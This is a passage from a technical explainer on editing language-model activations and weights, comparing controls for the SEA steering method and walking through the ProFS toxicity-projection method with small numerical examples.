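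A better control for SEA would also match the edit size. One option is to replace SEA's change to each activation with a random change of the same length. Another is to compute a projection from demonstrations of an unrelated behaviour and choose K to give the same average edit size. The second option is more realistic, because it would remove directions that the model uses heavily. Removing more random directions wouldn't work, because it would take about 3,900 of the 4,096 directions to remove 96% of the variance.

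If the matched control damaged general abilities as much as SEA does, edit size would be a good explanation for the damage. If the control also improved truthfulness as much as SEA does, SEA's choice of directions would not be working as its designers intended.

### Protecting directions that all text shares

If distance is an unreliable guide to harm, another approach is to decide in advance what an edit must not touch. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, do this in a method called ProFS, which projects toxic directions out of a model's weights. It needs pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and has four steps at each edited layer:

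1. Subtract the activation for each non-toxic sentence from that for its toxic partner.
2. Compute the average non-toxic activation, μ, and project its direction out of all the differences.
3. Compute the SVD of the results and take the top k directions as toxic. These form the projection P.
4. Replace the MLP's output weights W with (I − P)W.

The last step has the same effect as editing activations. If h is the input to these weights, then (I − P)Wh is the MLP's output with the toxic directions projected out, apart from any constant that the MLP adds. ProFS therefore makes the same kind of change as SEA's negative projection, at the same place in the model, but chooses its directions differently. It also adds no computation when the model runs. SEA's full method can't be built into the weights because its rescaling depends on the text.

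The subtraction in the first step removes much of what the two sentences have in common. SEA's negative projection has no such subtraction. Uppaal and colleagues model each activation as the sum of a multiple of μ, a toxic part, a part that reflects the context, and noise. Both sentences in a pair have the same context part, so the subtraction cancels it.

The second step is meant to protect μ, because the multiple of μ may differ between the two sentences and so not cancel. In GPT-2, Uppaal and colleagues found that the vocabulary tokens whose vectors align best with μ were common words and punctuation, such as "and", "the" and the comma. After they removed μ from the differences, the top two directions matched swear words, while the third and fourth matched general topics, such as disclaimers and nations. The choice of k therefore matters, because k = 4 would also remove some ordinary content.

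Without the second step, which removes the μ component from the differences, the edit could do considerable damage. Suppose μ points along the first of two entries, toxicity lies along the second, and every pair differs by (3, 1). The top direction of the differences is then about (0.95, 0.32), so the projection would mostly remove what the model needs for common words. The second step changes the differences to (0, 1), so the projection removes only toxicity. In practice, Uppaal and colleagues found that the top direction of the differences before the second step was numerically the same as μ. The uncentred version of SEA's negative projection has a similar weakness.

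The protection can also go too far, because it shields any part of the unwanted behaviour that lies along μ. In the earlier example with geography and biology prompts, the good answers had activations (4, −5) and (−4, −5), and the bad ones had (4, 5) and (−4, 5). The differences are all (0, 10), which correctly identifies the hallucination entry. But the average good activation, (0, −5), lies along the same line, so the second step would remove the differences and leave nothing to edit. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, μ is unlikely to match the unwanted direction so exactly, but any overlap will weaken the edit. One can measure this trade-off by running ProFS with and without the second step, adjusting k until both versions reduce toxicity equally, and comparing how well the two models still write ordinary text.
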